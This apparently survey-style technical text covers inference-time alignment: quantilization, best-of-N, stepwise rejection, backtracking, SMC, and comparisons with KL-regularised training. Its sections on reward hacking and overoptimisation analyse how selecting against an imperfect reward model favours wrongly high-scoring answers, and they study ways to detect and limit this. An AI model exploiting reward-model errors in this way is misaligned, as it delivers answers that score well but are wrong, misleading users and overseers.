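If the base policy gives dangerous instructions once in a million responses, a policy with M = 50 does so at most once in 20,000. This bound holds exactly for the sampled version too, however far it is from the ideal policy in total variation. Best-of-N satisfies the same bound with N in place of M, so each extra draw weakens its guarantee. The top-fraction policy has the highest expected score of all policies under the cap, which limits the increase in harm.

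The guarantee limits harm only relative to the base policy. If the base policy's expected harm is already high, or it has some chance of causing a catastrophe, a fifty-fold increase may be unacceptable. The increase can reach the full factor of M if all the harmful responses score well. It also compounds across steps, so choosing each of three successive steps with M = 50 can make a harmful sequence 125,000 times as probable. Ranking whole sequences avoids this compounding, but then the top 1/50 of sequences must include some that are good enough to be useful.

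The bound also doesn't show that a larger M is worth its risk. Suppose that scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and that the true value of a response is its score minus an unseen harm, which averages 0.0002 under the base policy. The guaranteed value is then 1 − 1/(2M) − 0.0002 · M, which peaks at 0.98 when M is 50 and is slightly below zero when M is 5,000. *When to use quantilization* makes a similar comparison and concludes that imitating the base distribution is best for many reward functions. Quantilizing is better if some fairly common actions are substantially better than typical ones.

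### Right-or-wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, regret in win rate is half the regret in accuracy, so the choice between win rate and expected reward doesn't matter. The two error measures also agree if the scorer only passes or fails answers, since misgrading a small fraction q of them gives ε_RM² = q and ε_pw of about q.

Most reward models give graded scores, however, which makes the pairwise bound uninformative. Two correct answers have the same true reward, so any difference in their scores counts as half an error. If no scores are tied, ε_pw is at least 1/4, even when every correct answer outscores every wrong one. Predicting best-of-N accuracy then requires looking at the scores of correct and wrong answers separately.

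*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* does this. The comparison of upper tails mentioned earlier decides the accuracy for very large N. At the start, typical scores matter instead: going from one draw to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half of the time. Combining the two conditions gives four phases:

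| A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Stronger upper tail | Typical accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answers | Rises towards 1 |
| No | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 1 |
| Yes | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| No | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0 |

The third row describes reward hacking. The two conditions determine only the start and end of the curve, so accuracy can change direction more often in between if the score distributions are irregular.

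If both sets of scores are normal, the means decide the start and the standard deviations decide the end. Reward hacking occurs when correct answers have the higher mean, μ_c > μ_w, but wrong answers vary more, σ_w > σ_c. The highest of N normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N), and setting this equal for correct and wrong answers gives a turning point of

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

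N* is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With a gap of 1 between the means, N* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

N* also doesn't account for how rare correct answers are. The paper describes it as a rough crossover point, not the exact optimum, and the two can be far apart. Suppose 10% of answers are correct and their scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers' scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. N* is again about 3,000, but accuracy peaks at about 42% with around 60 draws and falls to about 26% by N*. With sampling from the top 1/40, accuracy would instead level off at 44% as N grows.

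### How fast accuracy improves

Even when correct answers have the stronger tail, the failure rate falls slowly with an imperfect scorer. With a perfect checker, the failure rate is (1 − p)^N, which for p = 0.02 halves with every 34 extra draws. With normal scores and a ratio of standard deviations s = σ_c/σ_w above 1, it falls roughly as N^−(s² − 1), apart from slower-changing factors. For s = 1.2, each halving multiplies the required number of draws by almost five. The paper's main formula has the exponent 2(s − 1), which comes from an approximation that is inaccurate for normal scores, but its appendix derives the correct exponent. If the standard deviations are equal and correct answers only have the higher mean, the failure rate still tends to zero, but more slowly than any power of N.

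### A warning sign, and how well it works

A developer cannot compute N* without knowing which answers are correct. The paper's stopping rule therefore fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and treats the component with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. If the other component has the larger variance, the rule estimates N* and stops once it has drawn that many responses, with a minimum of 32. It then returns the best response.

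The researchers tested the rule on 2,878 problem-model pairs in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses per pair. Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, wrong answers also had the larger variance in score, which is the condition for reward hacking when scores are normally distributed. The table shows percentage accuracy for four reward models with up to 8,192 draws. "Declining" refers to cases where reward hacking occurred.

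| Reward model | All: best-of-N | All: with stopping | Declining: 32 draws | Declining: best-of-N | Declining: with stopping | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 27.6% |
| Skywork 4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 25.2 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 15.7 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 27.9% |
| Llama 8B (RewardBench 2) | 34.3 | 35.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32.0% |

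The rule uses between a fifth and a third less compute with almost no change in overall accuracy. On the declining cases, it recovers less than half of the loss, and stopping at 32 draws would have been better for all four reward models. We would expect this if N* is often too high, though a developer could not have known in advance which cases would decline.

Overall accuracy rose with N for all four reward models, although the normal model predicts eventual decline in 71% of cases. The decline may start only beyond 8,192 draws, or the upper tails of the score distributions may not be normal. Some evidence supports the second explanation. On competition mathematics problems answered by Pythia-12B, the smallest Skywork model's scores passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality on only 45% of problems for correct answers and 23% for wrong ones. When scores are not normal, a variance estimated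 mostly from typical scores is a weak guide to which answers will dominate the highest scores.

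## Rejecting during generation instead of at the end

When a sampler scores only finished responses, the computation it needs grows with the product of all the per-token density ratios. If it could score partial responses, it could reject one step at a time and keep the text it had already accepted. The computation would then grow with a sum over steps instead of a product. The difficulty is estimating how well each partial response will turn out.

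### Splitting the target into steps

Suppose a response has H steps, and write y_{1:h} for the first h of them. A step can be a token, a sentence or one round of refinement in a diffusion model. The soft value of a partial response is

v(y_{1:h}) = log E_{π_ref}[exp(r(y)/β) | y_{1:h}],

the log of the average exponentiated reward if the base policy writes the rest. It equals r(y)/β for a finished response and log Z for an empty one. The soft value differs from the expected reward because it favours a small chance of an excellent ending. With β = 0.1, a 1% chance of reward 1 (and otherwise 0) has a soft value of 5.4, while a certain reward of 0.5 has a soft value of 5.

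Now reweight each step of the base policy by the change in soft value:

π*(y_h | y_{1:h−1}) = π_ref(y_h | y_{1:h−1}) · exp(v(y_{1:h}) − v(y_{1:h−1})).

These probabilities add up to one because exp(v) at a partial response is the average of exp(v) over its possible next steps. Multiplying them over all H steps cancels every intermediate value and leaves π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, the KL-tilted policy.

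The exponential factor is the density ratio of a single step. If it never exceeds C_step, a sampler can propose a step from the base policy and accept it with probability ratio / C_step. It accepts one proposal in C_step on average, so a response of H steps takes C_step · H draws on average. The value of the current partial response replaces the unknown normalising constant.

### Ten steps

Suppose the base policy gets each step of a ten-step problem right half of the time, and the target is the base policy conditioned on every step being right. The target is then twice as likely as the base policy to produce each correct step, and 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely to produce a fully correct response. Rejecting only finished responses takes 1,024 responses on average, or 10,240 steps, to get one that is accepted. Abandoning a response at its first mistake and starting again reduces the average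 to 2,046 steps. Resampling only the mistaken step and keeping the steps before it reduces the average to 20 steps.

A ratio of 2 per step is the worst case here. If the target gets each step right 90% of the time, the largest step ratio is 1.8, and sampling takes 357 responses when rejecting at the end or 18 step draws when rejecting at each step. The reduction also depends on the target. If the whole-response ratio is only 50, rejecting by steps cannot reduce the amount of generation by more than a factor of 50.

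Rejecting at each step can even take more draws than rejecting at the end. The largest step ratio can exceed the largest whole-response ratio, although Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) state in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that it never does. Suppose the first step is A or B with equal probability. After A the second step is always right, and after B it is right one time in 1,000. The whole-response ratio is just under 2, yet a right step after B has a ratio of 1,000. A sampler that used 1,000 as its cap everywhere would need about 2,000 step draws. With the correct cap at each point, it would need about four, because it would almost never accept B.

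### How errors in the values add up

Developers usually train a network on finished base-policy responses to predict the soft values. Researchers call a network that scores partial responses a process verifier or process reward model.

Small errors in such a network can accumulate. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the base policy picks each token uniformly from a, b and c, and the target forbids c. The estimated value is correct except when the latest token is a, when it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε. A stepwise sampler then picks token a slightly too often at every step. With ε = 0.1, the total variation distance between its output and the target is about 0.19 after 100 tokens, 0.55 after 1,000 and 0.98 after 10,000.

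In the second example, the estimate is one token late, so each partial response gets the value it had before its latest token. No estimate is wrong by more than a factor of two, but the estimate doesn't depend on the token being chosen, so the sampler reproduces the base policy.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* shows that the total variation after t steps is at most 2tε. Here ε is the Bellman error, the largest relative difference between the estimated value of a partial response and the average over its next steps. For 500 steps, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.1%.

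Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, use the average squared error instead. Since adding a constant to the reward does not change the target, their bound for rewards between 0 and R can be written as

TV ≤ ½ · exp(R/β) · √(Σ_h E_{π_ref}[(v̂ − v)²]),

where v̂ is the learned soft value. With R = 1, β = 0.5 and 100 estimates that each have a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the bound is 0.37. At β = 0.1 it is about 1,100 and guarantees nothing.

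### Learnable Chernoff Baselines

Even with good values, a fixed cap is wasteful, as the A-or-B example shows. Madhow and colleagues learn a cap that depends on the current partial response s. Their sampler accepts a proposed continuation s′ with probability

min(1, exp(v̂(s′) − b(s) − τ)).

Here b(s) is a learned prediction of the value after the next step, and τ is a safety margin. The method is in effect the clipped rejection sampler applied at every step, with a clipping level adapted to the current state.

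The user chooses δ, the permitted probability that a proposal's value exceeds the cap. The margin comes from the Chernoff bound. For any λ > 0,

P(v̂(s′) − b(s) > τ) ≤ exp(−λτ) · E[exp(λ(v̂(s′) − b(s)))],

and τ is the number that makes the right-hand side equal to δ. Training chooses b and λ, with λ above 2, to minimise

J = (1/λ) · {log E[exp(λ(v̂ − b))] + log E[exp(−λ(v̂ − b))] + 2 log(1/δ)}.

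J is small when b predicts v̂ closely. Apart from training error, each step adds at most 2δ · e^J/(1 − c)² to the total variation and takes at most e^J/(1 − c)² proposals on average, where c limits how often proposals may exceed the cap at any single state.

For instance, suppose the values of possible next steps are normally distributed around b(s) with a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ = 0.0001. The cap is then 0.43 above b(s), and the sampler needs about 1.5 proposals per step. Over 32 steps, the bound on the total variation is about 0.015.

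This bound covers only the distance to the distribution defined by the *learned* values, and the distance from there to the KL-tilted policy depends on how accurate those values are. The theorem also assumes that c is below 1 at every state. A weaker version allows exceptions but adds their probability to the error, and the researchers estimated this addition at 0.10 in total when they checked a language model. The allowance for training the caps on finite data contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range and with the largest λ allowed, and this factor is about 10^17 for the language experiment below at β = 0.3. In practice, the researchers set the allowance to zero and used δ = 0.5, at which the bound exceeds 1 for a single step. The theory therefore gives a reason why the method should work, but the evidence that it works in these experiments is empirical.

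### The experiments with learned caps

The first experiment used a diffusion model that generates points in the plane from two clusters. The reward was for landing in a region that the base model hits about once in 900 samples. Sampling with learned caps took 5.5 times as many model queries as unguided generation. Stepwise rejection with a fixed cap took 69 times as many as unguided generation, which is 12.5 times as many as learned caps. Best-of-N needed N = 40 to produce similar-looking samples, or about 7 times as many queries as learned caps.

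All three fell well short of the KL-tilted target. Best-of-N needed N = 45 to match the learned caps' share of samples in the rewarded region, which implies a share of about 5%, compared with about 14% for the target at the temperature used, β = 0.2. Most of the shortfall comes from errors in the learned values, since the fixed-cap sampler uses the same values and also falls short. Taking the best of three guided samples closed the gap but used about ten times as much compute as unguided sampling. Rejecting finished samples would reach the target without learned values, but would take about 127 draws.

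The second experiment used LLaDA, a language diffusion model with 8 billion parameters that starts from fully masked text and fills in tokens over 32 steps. The task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences start with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of the reward.

| Method | Average reward | All three letters correct | Model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.766 | 52.0% | 32.0 |
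| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 74.6% | 64.0 |
| Fixed cap, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 70.6% | 63.3 |
| Learned cap, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 74.2% | 38.7 |
| Fixed cap, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 83.2% | 403.2 |
| Learned cap, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 81.8% | 51.0 |

Learned caps matched best-of-2 with 40% fewer queries, and got all three letters right more often than best-of-2 with 20% fewer. But training the value and cap networks took 7,500 sample generations, or 240,000 queries, for this one prompt. At β = 0.3, the queries saved relative to best-of-2 would equal those used in training after about 9,500 stories.

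A network that works across prompts would spread this compute over many of them. On 102 held-out prompts of a similar form, learned caps raised the reward by 0.50 standard deviations using 1.75 times the compute of unguided generation, while best-of-2 raised it by 0.55 using twice the compute. The advantage over best-of-2 is much smaller here, though the experiment used a small value network and little tuning.

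### Backtracking

A stepwise sampler never revisits an accepted step. Rohatgi and colleagues show that letting it delete steps can stop errors from accumulating. Their algorithm, VGB, is a random walk over partial responses. At a partial response s, the walk stays put half of the time, which is a standard way to guarantee convergence. Otherwise, it deletes the last step with probability proportional to V̂(s), or adds a step a with probability proportional to π_ref(a | s) · V̂(s, a), where V̂ is the estimate of exp(v). VGB generalises Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 random walk for approximate counting.

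The partial responses form a tree in which the branch leading to s has weight π_ref(s) · V̂(s). At each step, the walk picks a neighbouring branch with probability proportional to its weight. In the long run, such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the branches that meet there. A finished response y has only one branch, with weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) if the final scores are exact. The finished responses therefore follow the KL-tilted policy even if every intermediate value is wrong, although those errors affect how long the walk takes.

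If every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value, about H² · (1 + ε)^4 · log(1/δ) moves are enough to bring the distribution of finished responses within δ of the target, up to logarithmic factors. The walk may stop at an unfinished response, and repeating it until it ends at a finished one raises the total number of moves to order H³, though a modified version takes only order H². If the estimates are accurate only on average, the number of moves grows as H^5 and the guarantee is weaker, because the walk is only guaranteed to give most of the target's responses a reasonable fraction of their target probability.

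Even H² moves take a lot of compute. With exact values, the walk is equally likely to go forwards or backwards, so it takes 100 moves on average to finish the ten-step problem and a million to finish a 1,000-token response. Backtracking makes sense when the values are too inaccurate for plain stepwise rejection and the response has few steps, for instance when each step is a paragraph.

The condition on the estimates is also stronger than a bound on the Bellman error at each step, because a Bellman error of 1% per step allows the value itself to be wrong by a factor of 145 over 500 steps. The exponential lower bounds in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models* assume a fixed Bellman error, so they do not contradict the guarantee for VGB.

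The experiments used small models and short outputs, and stopped each walk at the first finished response, which can bias the results. Rohatgi and colleagues had a language model with half a billion parameters write test cases for a Python function. VGB reproduced the target's distribution of lengths better than stepwise rejection, with an error of 70 against 92 (standard errors of about 8 and 7), but the two methods did not clearly differ on two other measures. Later, *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) applied the same principle to masked diffusion models, backtracking by masking tokens again and adding momentum so that the walk reverses direction less often. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) applied it to continuous outputs.

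None of this protects against a wrong final score, because the walk converges to whatever target that score defines. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* gives an example of a word puzzle that a majority vote over base-model samples answers correctly but the paper's own verifier-guided sampler gets wrong, because the verifier scores a mistaken line of reasoning above the correct one.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

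Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) maintains N partial responses, called particles, and extends each one at every step using the base policy. It then weights each particle by the ratio of its new estimated value to its old one and samples the next N particles with replacement, in proportion to these weights, which tends to duplicate high-weight particles and drop low-weight ones.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* proves that

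TV ≤ √(C_step/N) · (H + Σ_{h<H} √χ²_h),

where χ²_h is the χ²-divergence between the correct distribution of partial responses at step h and the one that the estimated values imply. Unlike the guarantee for VGB in total variation, this needs only average accuracy. SMC also takes H parallel rounds, whereas VGB takes at least order H² moves in sequence.

The bound can be very loose. For the ten-step problem with exact values, it requires 20,000 particles for an error of 0.1. But SMC fails there only if all the particles make a mistake at the same step, which happens in about 1% of runs with ten particles. The number of particles SMC needs can still grow with length, however. Even with exact values, it needs at least order √H particles on some problems where stepwise rejection needs only one.

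The paper therefore combines the two in a modified algorithm that fills each place in the next generation by picking a particle at random, proposing a step and accepting or rejecting it. This removes C_step and the first H from the bound, so the error is zero when the values are exact. The expected number of step draws is N · H times the cap on the estimated step ratio. For ten steps with χ²_h = 0.01 and a cap of 2, an error of at most 0.1 takes 100 particles and about 2,000 step draws.

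The paper also proves that, when values are wrong by a constant factor, no method that chooses its particles without looking ahead can succeed with fewer than about log H/(4 log log H) particles, where H is the number of steps. This bound is mainly of theoretical interest, since it is still below two for a million steps.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models* gives a guarantee for SMC in which the error falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. The guarantee requires a Bellman error of at most order 1/H everywhere and a limit on how much the value can change in one step. Under the same conditions, the paper also analyzes a method that generates whole responses by stepwise guidance and corrects them with a Metropolis–Hastings test, as QAlign does. The number of tests this method needs grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

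In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, SMC with 32 particles was at least as accurate as best-of-32 on the vast majority of Math500 problems. Each method ran 100 times per problem, using a small Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and returned the candidate with the highest final score. The researchers also varied the sharpness of the value estimates on ten problems. A larger χ²-divergence often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what the bound suggests. They suspect that sharper estimates eliminate wrong partial solutions more effectively but also lose some correct ones. Losing correct solutions matters when the goal is to sample from the target distribution, but not when one correct answer is enough.

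Resampling also reduces diversity, because many particles end up with the same opening. In the LLaDA story task, Madhow and colleagues found that SMC achieved high rewards only by losing diversity, and that learned caps came closer to the intended reward distribution at every setting they tried. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis–Hastings moves after resampling to restore some of the diversity.

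For hard constraints such as valid JSON, rejection and SMC work well together. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) rejects forbidden tokens one at a time and computes weights that correct for the resulting bias. The number of constraint checks grows with the KL divergence between the model's constrained and unconstrained distributions, so a model that already tends to obey the constraint needs few checks.

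### Access to partial responses

Every method in this section has to stop at a partial response, score it and continue from it. Unlike best-of-N and whole-response rejection, these methods cannot run on an interface that returns only finished responses. Madhow and colleagues say their method needs only API access, but they mean an API that can sample each generation step separately.

Stepwise rejection and basic SMC work with an ordinary language model if the caller can supply the beginning of an answer and limit the length of the continuation. They need no token probabilities. Standard VGB also needs the probability of every possible next token. A version for longer steps uses rejection sampling instead, but the user must know roughly how large the step ratios and value errors can be.

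## Comparison with training-time alignment

Best-of-N and rejection sampling use extra compute for every answer, while training-time alignment uses most of its compute once, in advance. Both can target the same KL-tilted policy, so we can compare how closely they approximate it, what they assume and how much compute they need.

### Closeness to the target

KL-regularised training maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base policy. The proof in the first section rewrote this objective as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). A trained policy π therefore falls short of the best possible value by exactly

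β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the same identity for multi-step problems, where the divergence is between whole trajectories. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then converts a training guarantee into a bound on total variation. With β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.001 means a KL divergence of 0.01 nats and a total variation of at most 0.071. The same shortfall gives a weaker bound when β is smaller, such as 0.22 at β = 0.01.

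This guarantee holds only on average over prompts, because the training objective also averages over prompts. An average divergence of 0.01 nats over 100 prompts could mean a perfect match on 99 of them and a divergence of 1 nat on the other. On that prompt, the model might always return a response that the target returns only 37% of the time, which is a total variation distance of 0.63.

The earlier bound of exp(−N/C∞) implies that a rejection sampler reaches 0.071 with about 2.7 · C∞ draws, or 133 draws for C∞ = 50, on every prompt where the bound on the ratio holds.

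On the training objective, a policy's shortfall from the optimum is β times its KL divergence from the target. The sampler's output is a mixture of the target and the base policy, and KL divergence is convex, so the sampler's shortfall is at most F times the base policy's, where F is the probability that every draw fails. In the two-outcome example, where β is about 0.218, the base policy has a shortfall of 0.139. With 230 draws, the bound on the sampler's shortfall is 0.0013 and the actual shortfall is about 0.00001. Best-of-230 overshoots the target and has a shortfall of 0.081. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use the same identity to measure how far best-of-N is from the tilted policy.

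The sampling guarantee requires a reward model, a usable upper bound on the weights, and a base policy that covers the target well enough to keep N practical. It doesn't require any optimisation. The training guarantee assumed a shortfall of 0.001. Achieving that takes enough data, a model class that contains a policy close to the target, and an optimiser that finds it. A developer also cannot determine the shortfall from a training run, because the best possible value, β log Z, is unknown.

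The lower bound E_N does not apply to training. With a single draw, a trained model can return a response a million times as often as the base policy did. Training also removes a safeguard that selection provides, because no rule for selecting among N draws can make a harmful response more than N times as probable as it was under the base policy.

### How much data training needs

Theorems on training also count "samples", but these are pieces of training data, not draws per prompt. Liu considers a problem with K combinations of state and action and an effective horizon of H steps. Up to logarithms, coming within ε of the optimal objective takes on the order of

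K · H³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

observed transitions, and no algorithm can do with fewer when ε is small enough. Liu assumes that the rewards are known and that the learner has to discover where each action leads. For a language model writing text, it is the other way round. The next state is simply the text so far plus one token, and the reward is the unknown part. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents acting in an uncertain environment.

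The reason for the rate does carry over. An error of size e in the estimated values changes log-probabilities by about e/β. The KL divergence is quadratic in small changes, so the shortfall is of order e²/β instead of e. Once the errors are smaller than β, the data needed grows as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, study a setting closer to alignment. There are S prompts with A possible responses each, and the learner sees n noisy ratings of responses drawn from the base policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the achievable shortfall, up to logarithms, is

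- S · A · C∞/(β · n) if n is at least of order S · A · C∞/β²,
- √(S · A · C∞/n) if n is smaller.

Matching lower bounds hold in both cases. The algorithm averages the ratings of each response, subtracts a penalty that is larger for responses with few ratings, and tilts the base policy by the result. Because of the penalty, only the target's own largest ratio matters, not the ratios of every policy the learner might have chosen.

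For 1,000 prompts with 100 responses each, C∞ = 50 and β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.001 requires on the order of 50 billion ratings. This is far too pessimistic for a neural reward model, because the theorem treats every prompt and response as unrelated. In earlier bounds for reward models that generalise, the logarithm of the size of the model class replaces the number of prompts and responses. Halving the guaranteed total variation still takes four times as many ratings, while a rejection sampler halves its error with only about 0.7 · C∞ more draws.

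The 50 billion ratings are needed to learn the reward, whereas the figure of 133 draws assumes the rejection sampler already has it, so comparing the two numbers does not show that sampling is better than training. The algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyse outputs a formula, π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z, and one still has to produce responses from it, for example by training a network to match the formula or by rejection sampling. The data requirement applies to both methods.

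### Learning the reward from scratch

Most theory of inference-time alignment takes the reward model as given. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study the case where the learner must also learn the reward. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and the base policy gives a good one with probability at least γ on almost every prompt. The training data consist of prompts, each with k responses from the base policy and labels showing which are good. Given a new prompt and k fresh responses, the learner has to pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

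If each draw is good with probability at least γ, then (1/γ) · log(1/ε) draws are enough to include a good response with probability at least 1 − ε. This inference-time bound is familiar, and the new result concerns the training data. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a class of reward functions as the largest d for which the class shatters some d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The class shatters the pairs if it contains a matching reward function for each of the 2^d ways to choose which response in each pair is good and which is bad. They prove that a finite amount of data is enough if and only if this dimension is finite. Their learner trains a comparator for pairs of responses and then runs a tournament among the candidates.

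Learning to choose among responses can be much easier than learning the reward. Suppose that on each prompt either all responses are good or all are bad, with no pattern across prompts. Predicting the reward on a new prompt is then impossible, but no reward function in the class gives two responses to the same prompt different rewards. So any choice is as good as any other, and the alignment dimension is zero.

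The theorem assumes binary rewards and a true reward that belongs to the class. It establishes when finite data are enough, but not how many labels a developer would need. That number may also depend on k, since comparing more candidates gives the comparator more chances to make a mistake.

### The same floor for reward errors

With an imperfect reward model, no algorithm can guarantee regret below √C · ε_RM/4, and InferenceTimePessimism matches this lower bound up to a constant. A training method had already achieved the same rate.

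That method modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The KL-tilted policy satisfies r = β log w + β log Z, where w is its density ratio, so every policy implies a reward. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula and maximises the likelihood of the observed preferences. β log Z cancels because the formula depends only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt.

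Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, replace log w with w + log w to get χ²-preference optimisation, or χPO. This amounts to training with both a χ² and a KL penalty. The χ² penalty supplies the pessimism, and the KL penalty keeps every ratio above zero. With the χ² penalty alone, the policy would give some responses probability zero, and the reward could not be recovered from it.

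With n comparisons and a well-chosen β, the regret of χPO is at most of order

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, δ is the permitted probability that the guarantee fails, and V bounds the differences between implied rewards. The error of a reward model trained on n comparisons falls as 1/√n, so this is the same rate as the floor, √C · ε_RM, with ε_RM written in terms of n. The theorem assumes that the class contains the optimal regularised policy and that the optimiser finds the policy with the highest likelihood. The factor e^(2R), about 22,000 at R = 5, comes from the preference model. When one response is much better than another, annotators nearly always prefer it, so their answers give little information about the size of the gap.

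Huang and colleagues later moved the χ² penalty from training to inference, but this does not lower the floor, because the limit comes from missing information. The labels cover responses that the base policy commonly gives, while C measures how strongly the comparison policy favours responses that the base policy rarely gives. Drawing more samples or taking more gradient steps on the same comparisons adds no evidence about those rare responses.

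New labels help, and training has a practical advantage in collecting them. Online alignment methods collect feedback on responses from the policy being trained. The trained model can then serve as the next base policy, so responses that used to be rare become common enough for annotators to judge. A selection rule can also produce responses for labelling, but each one requires N draws.

### What the KL penalty loses

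The χ² penalty matters because a KL penalty can miss the floor's rate for every β. An example from Huang, Zhan and colleagues shows part of the reason. A safe response has base probability 1/2 and reward 1/2. Two rare responses each have base probability 1/(2n). One has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and the learner can tell which is which only from the data. All other responses have reward 0. In about 13% of datasets with n comparisons, neither rare response appears, so the learner may settle on the one with reward 0.

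A policy that always returns the safe response has an average ratio of only 2, so a good method should do nearly as well as that policy. But the KL-tilted policy multiplies the probability of the wrong response, relative to the safe one, by exp(1/(2β)). When β is below 1/(2 ln n), it returns the wrong response more often than the safe one. Every response in the training data, including the preferred ones, then becomes less probable than before. Several research groups have observed similar behavior with DPO. Under a χ² penalty, the wrong response's ratio grows only as 1/β, so its probability stays of order 1/(βn).

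In this example, a larger β solves the problem. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.109, the KL-tilted policy returns the safe response 98% of the time. But the same β must be used for all prompts. Suppose that other prompts have two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1/(2 ln n). On these prompts, any β large enough for the first prompt makes the policy return the worse response at least 27% of the time. For n = 100 million, the expected loss in reward is at least 0.007 on each of them, while the guarantee for χPO is of order 0.0001. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more elaborate construction in an appendix to prove that no choice of β fixes the problem for DPO.

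### The break-even point

Suppose that selection uses N draws per answer, that training costs as much as generating T answers, and that one draw from the trained model is as good as a selected response. Selection costs N · A for A answers and training costs T + A, so the two are equal at

A = T/(N − 1).

If each answer takes 100 draws and training uses as much compute as generating ten million answers, the break-even point is about 101,000 answers. The table varies the compute used for selection and keeps T at ten million.

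| Selection method | Cost per answer, in generated responses | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 draws, negligible scoring cost | 100 | 101,000 answers |
| 100 draws, scoring as expensive as generating | 200 | 50,000 answers |
| One draw at a time, 50 on average | 50 | 204,000 answers |
| 4 draws | 4 | 3.3 million answers |

A popular assistant quickly gives more answers than any of these figures, so training is usually more efficient for behaviour that every user should get. Selection suits a small number of difficult questions. It also suits targets that change often, because the count of answers restarts with each retraining. If the developer retrains every month, the model has to give 101,000 answers a month to justify the retraining.

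The assumption that both methods produce equally good responses favours training. If one draw from the trained model is worse than a selected response, comparing compute alone does not show which method is better.

### Best-of-N against reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against these smaller models, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured the true reward.

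Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The true reward, measured from the base policy's average, followed

- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N,
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are fitted separately for each method and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from data up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

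At the same KL divergence, reinforcement learning improved the policy less than best-of-N and also overoptimised less. This is weak evidence that best-of-N is the better method, because a policy can drift away from the base policy in ways that affect neither the score nor the true reward, and reinforcement learning seems to do a lot of this. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

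They also varied the KL penalty. The penalty did not improve the true reward at a given divergence and acted like stopping training early, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. This fits the later theory, in which a KL penalty protects poorly against reward errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward.

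*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) summarises other experiments in which best-of-N often had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than KL-regularised reinforcement learning. The same caution applies, because those comparisons also use KL divergence to measure how far each policy moves from the reference model.

One can match the two methods without a KL budget by converting N into a β. Faria and Smith derive an approximate conversion under strong assumptions. If scores have standard deviation σ, best-of-N resembles a tilted policy with β slightly above σ/√(2 ln N). For 100 draws, β is about 0.42σ. The two policies then have similar average scores but, as the earlier example with normal scores showed, quite different distributions.

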